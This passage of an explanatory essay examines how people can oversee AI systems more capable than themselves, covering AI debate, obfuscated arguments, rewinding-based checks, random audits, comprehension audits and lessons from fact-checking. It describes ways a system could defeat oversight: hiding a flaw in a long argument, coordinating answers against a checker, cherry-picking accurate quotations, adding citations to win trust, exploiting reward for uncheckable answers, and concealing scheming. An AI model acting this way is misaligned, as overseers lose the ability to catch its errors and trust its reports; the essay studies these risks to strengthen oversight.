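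Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch today, but it identifies the missing pieces, which makes it easier to see what an experiment on debate would need to show.

### An argument that hides its flaw

The invoice example worked because the opponent knew which half was wrong. But an obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters.

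Suppose a system supports a false conclusion with 1,024 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong, so each time the argument is split in half, it has to guess which half contains the flaw. It must guess correctly ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. It could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

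The first mathematical results supporting debate avoided this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer method, prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to name the faulty one. The method sets the rewards so that a prover should not gain by hiding a flaw.

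This method works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has about a 37% chance. No judge or estimator can reliably tell those two cases apart. For questions like this, the method returns no answer, which is safe but doesn't tell the developer whether the conclusion is true.

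### Checking a system without an honest opponent

Debate also assumes that one of the two debaters argues for the truth. If the debaters are copies of the same model and both conceal the same thing, the judge hears nothing useful. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that a weak checker doesn't need this assumption for some questions. The questions must be robust, meaning that the right answer stays the same even if a small share of the underlying judgements are wrong.

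A simplified example shows why robustness helps. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 customer complaints and reports that most mention a fault, when only 4,000 do. To reach that conclusion, it must have misclassified more than 1,000 complaints. A person who rereads 50 at random has less than a 1% chance of picking no misclassified ones, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

The system could still cheat if it learned which complaints the checker was rereading and adjusted its other answers to fit. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the system's state after it has done the work and restoring that state before each new question. The system then has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't coordinate its answers. This fails if the system can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

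The experiment used an image classifier in place of a human judge. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, while repeating the largest computation would have taken 67 million. Redoing the work was faster for computations with fewer than about seven million judgements. The theorem assumes the judgements are correct, so it does not help with mistakes the human judges would make. An argument that fails because of one bad step in 1,024 isn't robust, so obfuscated arguments remain a problem.

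### Does the gap only widen?

The rating formula depends on the difference between the two sides, so a system can improve a lot without becoming harder to oversee if its checkers improve as fast. People improve to some extent. DeepMind's unaided raters became more accurate with practice, but eight hours of coaching barely changed the results of Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters. Tools offer more room for improvement, because a person with a search engine, a program that verifies quotations or an AI critic can check things they couldn't check alone. But the strongest tools are AI systems, which may share the blind spots of the system they help to check.

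A wider gap in ability also doesn't always make oversight worse. Carro and colleagues thought the gap was largest for their human judges and the small AI models. Debate helped the humans, but the small models did worse or no better with it. In Engels and colleagues' framework, further gains in general ability stop mattering once both sides play a game perfectly. They tested the framework on a version of Nim, a game with a known perfect strategy. An overseer that knows the strategy does not fall behind when its opponent becomes more intelligent.

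Many tasks relevant to safety have no such ceiling, but abilities still vary by task. A system may be far better than its checkers at recalling facts but worse at judging whether an experiment was worth running. Such differences could let people correct a stronger system, as Shi and colleagues' panels suggested, as long as somebody knows which questions to give those people.

Some answers take much less ability to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 means trying one prime after another, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The genes that Claude proposed for building vaults were also easier to check than to find. A system far more capable than its checkers is much less of a problem when it can give answers of this kind.

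Checking a claim often stops being easy when the claim is that something does not exist. A programmer can confirm a reported security hole by running the attack, but there may be no short way to confirm that a large program has none. The claim that an AI system isn't scheming has the same problem. Debate helps to some extent, because an opponent as capable as the author is rewarded for finding a hole, and the judge only has to check the one it reports. If the opponent reports none, the judge still needs to know that it was trying, which is why the safety case requires evidence that neither debater is holding back.

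## Which fact-checking practices still work

Fact-checkers often check people who know more than they do, such as epidemiologists, economists and ministers with a department behind them. Some of their practices may therefore help people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The International Fact-Checking Network vets fact-checking organisations around the world. Its document *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out what members must do, and independent assessors judge each applicant on 31 criteria.

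The table sorts six practices by how well they transfer. The sorting is a judgement based on the evidence below, because the code does not cover AI systems in training.

| Practice | What it depends on | Does it carry over to AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a claim to its source | A source the claimant did not write | Yes, if such a source exists and the checker opens it |
| Seeing evidence before a verdict | Evidence the checker can weigh | Yes, if the checker can follow it and the system does not control all of it |
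| Checking a random sample as well as suspicious claims | A checker who recognises errors | Yes, if somebody has measured how many errors the checker misses |
| Keeping the checker independent | A checker the claimant cannot influence | Yes |
| Publishing methods and corrections | Readers who can repeat the work | Mostly no |
| Declining to rate what nobody can check | Willingness to give no verdict | Yes |

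### Tracing a claim to its source

Under the International Fact-Checking Network's code, fact-checkers should prefer primary sources and check each key part of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one exists. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network also asks for at least two in its code. But a checker first has to work out whether a source deserves any trust.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, gave the same web tasks to professional fact-checkers, historians with doctorates and first-year students at Stanford. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, they judged minimumwage.com, which looked like neutral research but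 came from a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

| Group | Average time before leaving the College's page | Score for judging the College (out of 2) | Found the firm behind minimumwage.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fact-checkers | 32 seconds | 2.0 | 100% |
| 10 historians | 88 seconds (two never left) | 0.7 | 60% |
| 25 students | 100 seconds (nine never left) | 0.16 | 40% |

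Most of the historians stayed on the website and judged it by its contents. The fact-checkers left almost at once to see what other people said about the organisation, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, looked the group up on Wikipedia and returned to the article over a minute later, knowing what to look for.

The study was small, and Wineburg called his participants "the opposite of a random sample" (Stanford News, 2017). The tasks also suited this method because they featured organisations that were not what they seemed. But the differences were large, and people can learn such skills. *Lateral reading* (2021), which tested an online college course, reports that earlier in-person teaching had made school and college students better at evaluating digital content.

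Lateral reading suits a weak checker because it doesn't require much knowledge of the subject; the fact-checkers relied on people who already knew the organisations. They also spent little time on persuasive pages, which limited how much those pages could influence them. This is useful against AI systems that win people over by making many claims.

The historians' mistakes show how citations can mislead readers. Seven of the ten commented on the references under the College's article, and they generally took them as a sign that the site was reliable. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, but the references revealed nothing about the group's agenda. A system trained on its checkers' approval could learn to add references because they win trust, whether or not anyone opens them.

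The AI counterpart is to require outputs in a form people can check. For example, DeepMind's AI rater had to supply exact quotations and web addresses. For AI-run research, the equivalent would be raw data, complete logs and code that others can rerun.

Checking an AI system's claim against a source works only if the source exists outside the system. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker et al., 2025) points out that the information needed to verify a claim is often not online, so fact-checkers have to contact experts or witnesses. When an AI system describes its own motives, there is no other witness to contact.

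### Seeing evidence before a verdict

DeepMind's raters did best when they saw what the AI had found without its conclusion, at least before they had much practice. Fact-checkers similarly gather the evidence themselves before they decide on a rating. According to Augenstein and colleagues, Community Notes usually supply missing context without calling a post true or false, which leaves the conclusion to the reader.

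The gap in ability limits this practice, since a checker who can't weigh the evidence gains little from seeing it first. Training adds a second problem if the system also chooses the evidence. If 100 studies bear on a question and 20 support a false answer, five picked at random would all support that answer only about once in 4,900 tries. A system that has learned what raters approve of could pick five of the 20 every time and quote each one accurately.

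The IFCN code addresses one-sided selection by requiring fact-checkers to present the evidence for and against a claim. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI fact-checkers, which tend to express doubt as a number without showing where the evidence conflicts. Its method points the model to passages that agree or conflict and has it cite them when explaining its uncertainty. In automatic tests, these explanations reflected the model's uncertainty better than explanations prompted without this guidance, and they agreed more closely with the gold labels.

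Conflicting evidence can show up only if the search finds both sides, so the system under review should not do all the searching. A person could do part of it, or a second system rewarded for finding counter-evidence could, as in AI debate.

### Checking a random sample

Under the code, fact-checkers should choose claims mainly by reach and importance. In its 2020 transparency report, IFCN adds that political parties rarely produce equal numbers of checkable claims, so members should not try to balance their checks artificially. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told Meta's Oversight Board that on any given day there are more than 200,000 claims it could check. Its AI tools narrow these to about 30, and a model then predicts which could do the most harm. Augenstein and colleagues note that paying organisations per fact-check encourages them to pick easy claims.

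Choosing which claims to check by their potential harm makes sense for a small staff trying to protect the public, but it can't show what share of all claims are false. People overseeing an AI system need to check suspicious outputs to catch the worst cases and a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. They can't rely on suspicion alone, because training may have taught the system to avoid whatever makes its checkers suspicious.

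Suppose an auditor checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors. If *p* is the true error rate and *c* is the share of errors the checker catches, the probability of this result is

(1 − c × p)^300

The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this probability less than 5%, which happens when c × p exceeds about 1%.

| Share of errors the checker catches | Highest error rate the audit leaves open |
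|---|---|
| All | about 1% |
| Half | about 2% |
| One in ten | about 10% |

The checker in the earlier calculation about training caught 50% of errors at first, 18% after one round and about 10% in the end. If that checker did the audit at each stage and found no errors, the limit would rise from 2% to 5.5% and then to 10%, even though the audit result looked the same each time. Checking about 3,000 outputs would bring the limit back down to 1%, but no sample, however large, would reveal errors the checker never recognises.

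The audit is therefore only as good as the estimate of *c*. Planting errors or comparing two checkers' lists can provide an estimate, but both methods leave out errors that nobody recognises.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes checking people's understanding of AI-written work, partly by random sampling. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield worry that AI now writes most of the code at leading developers while people read less and less of it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks pieces of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, some at random and others because of warning signs. The people responsible then answer questions in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, and may use AI only to find and display their work. If nobody on the team understands an important part, the team fails, and the company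 must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has corrected this.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If 25% of projects would fail but auditors recognised only half of the failures, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of revealing one.

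Nobody has yet tried such an audit at an AI company, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Bodkin and colleagues do have evidence that reviewers are stretched, from a study of changes to open-source code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, excluding those submitted in bulk by automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may understand a change without commenting on it.

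The audits also don't require contributors to explain the underlying causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. This is fair to them, but a team could pass without knowing whether its new model is scheming.

### Keeping the checker independent

The IFCN does not admit organisations if a government, party or politician controls their editorial work. Independent members must name every source that provides 5% or more of their revenue. The network also keeps some distance between applicants and their assessors by charging each applicant $200 towards the cost of assessment and paying an outside assessor $350 itself.

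AI developers usually have more power over the people who assess them. Outside evaluators depend on a developer for access, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that auditors who also depend on it for income may hesitate to report failures. They want auditors to step aside from projects they have worked on, and companies to rotate auditors between teams. They consider compulsory outside audits, in which the developer cannot choose the auditor, a strong version of this protection.

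These rules would be enough for a fact-checker, because nobody trains politicians on the verdicts. An AI developer could hire an independent panel and still lose the benefit of its independence by training a model on the panel's ratings. So independent oversight of an AI system also requires keeping some checks out of its training.

The GPT-4o update gives some evidence that checks work better when they rely on information kept out of training. The warning about the update came from testers, not from the thumbs data that OpenAI had used in training. METR similarly found the chain of thought useful, and OpenAI avoids training against it.

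A check kept out of training still wears out if developers use it too often. Suppose a test misses a certain flaw 10% of the time. A developer that tests one flawed model has a 90% chance of catching the flaw. If the developer responds to each failure by making another version without finding the cause, and tests up to ten versions that all have the flaw, there is a 65% chance that one of them passes:

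1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The calculation assumes that the test's mistakes on different versions are independent. It is a reason to record every attempt and to investigate failures before testing again.

Independence also matters when the checker is another AI system. Full Fact calls X's use of AI to review AI-written notes "a faded facsimile of a viable model". Full Fact has an interest here, because platforms have been cutting their funding for fact-checkers. Volunteers also still decide which notes X shows. But the criticism does apply to X's own AI writer, where one version of Grok screens notes that another has written.

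Keeping a checker independent still works when overseeing superhuman AI because it doesn't depend on finding an expert or a public source. A developer can arrange most of this independence today. Independence won't make a weak checker better, but it prevents the system from adapting to that checker's weaknesses.

### Publishing methods and corrections

Members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) must publish their methods and enough detail about their sources for readers to repeat the work. They must also correct mistakes openly and tell readers that violations of the network's code can be reported to the IFCN. Readers can therefore act as extra checkers at no cost to the organisation.

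Readers can check an AI system's work only if they can see it. Most of what an AI system produces inside a company is private, and outsiders often lack the data to repeat the work, as Mestre found when he questioned how Claude had discovered the enzyme system. Even when outputs are public, as Community Notes are, someone still has to check them.

Publishing a fact-check can also spoil it as a test of AI models. Full Fact asks the major models about the claims it is checking, before and after publishing its fact-checks. It says nearly all of the models use them within hours. This helps people who ask about those claims, but once the answer is online, asking a model the same question no longer shows whether it could have worked out the answer without help.

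Comprehension audits deal with this by publishing the standard but keeping the questions secret. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then announce the meeting too late for people to study what they should already have understood. The company can publish a redacted report afterwards. If the team appeals, the review board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that appealing doesn't give the team time to prepare for another. Bodkin and colleagues designed these rules for people who might cram, but a model that trains on published test questions poses a similar problem.

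Corrections add little because they cover only the mistakes that somebody notices, so publication mostly fails as a way of finding errors in private or very advanced outputs. Outsiders can still use published standards to check whether a company has kept its promises, and developers can release test questions they no longer use.

### Declining to rate what nobody can check

The code requires members to tell readers what they can't fact-check. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) asked 29 fact-checkers from IFCN member organisations operating in 41 countries which claims they would leave to others.

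Participants thought Community Notes worked well for simple, low-stakes claims, such as an old photograph presented as new. They wanted professionals to handle claims that are hotly disputed, need expertise or could cause harm. Many also wanted people to supervise any AI that writes notes. One participant worried about AI "sounding persuasive and confident even when inaccurate".

From these views, Bozkurt and colleagues developed a model with several levels. AI sorts the posts that users flag and helps draft notes, volunteers add context to the easier posts, and professionals investigate the hard ones. Volunteers can pass a claim up to the professionals if it proves too difficult.

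The researchers collected opinions through interviews and did not test the model. They held the interviews between May and September 2025 and asked about AI notes as something that would arrive soon, so participants were mostly predicting. Everyone interviewed already used generative AI at work, and fact-checkers who don't might be more sceptical.

Passing a difficult claim up to experts works only if one of them can check it. When an AI system's output is beyond every available expert, the checker can only decline to rate it. Declining carries over well to AI oversight because it requires no outside source, no expert and no ability to follow the system's argument. Some oversight methods, such as prover-estimator debate, already include it.

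The consequences of declining to judge have to be different for AI, though. When a fact-checker declines to rate a claim, the politician can go on repeating it. An overseer who declines to rate an AI output achieves nothing if the developer uses it anyway. Bodkin and colleagues include a rule that avoids this. If a team doesn't hold its audit meeting in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", and the project faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place. They wrote the rule for missed meetings, but a developer could apply it to questions its auditors can't judge.

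Training needs a similar rule for answers nobody can check. Suppose an approved answer gets one point, a rejected answer gets none, and an uncheckable answer gets half a point. A model whose checkable answers are approved 40% of the time would score higher by giving uncheckable ones, so training would push it to do that. Giving uncheckable answers no points removes this incentive, but the model also gets no points for true answers that nobody can confirm.

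Checkers also have to recognise when they can't judge a claim. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so checkers' own sense of doubt is a poor guide to when they should decline a claim. Fact-checkers can decline whole categories, such as opinions, without judging each case. Overseers could likewise decide in advance which kinds of claim they will not approve on the available evidence. A system's statements about its own motives would be an obvious candidate.

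The claim that a more capable successor is safe might be another. A developer that followed the rule would then have to hold back its new system while competitors released theirs. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same competitive pressure to weaken comprehension audits over time, and they think outside rules binding all the competing companies would be the strongest protection.
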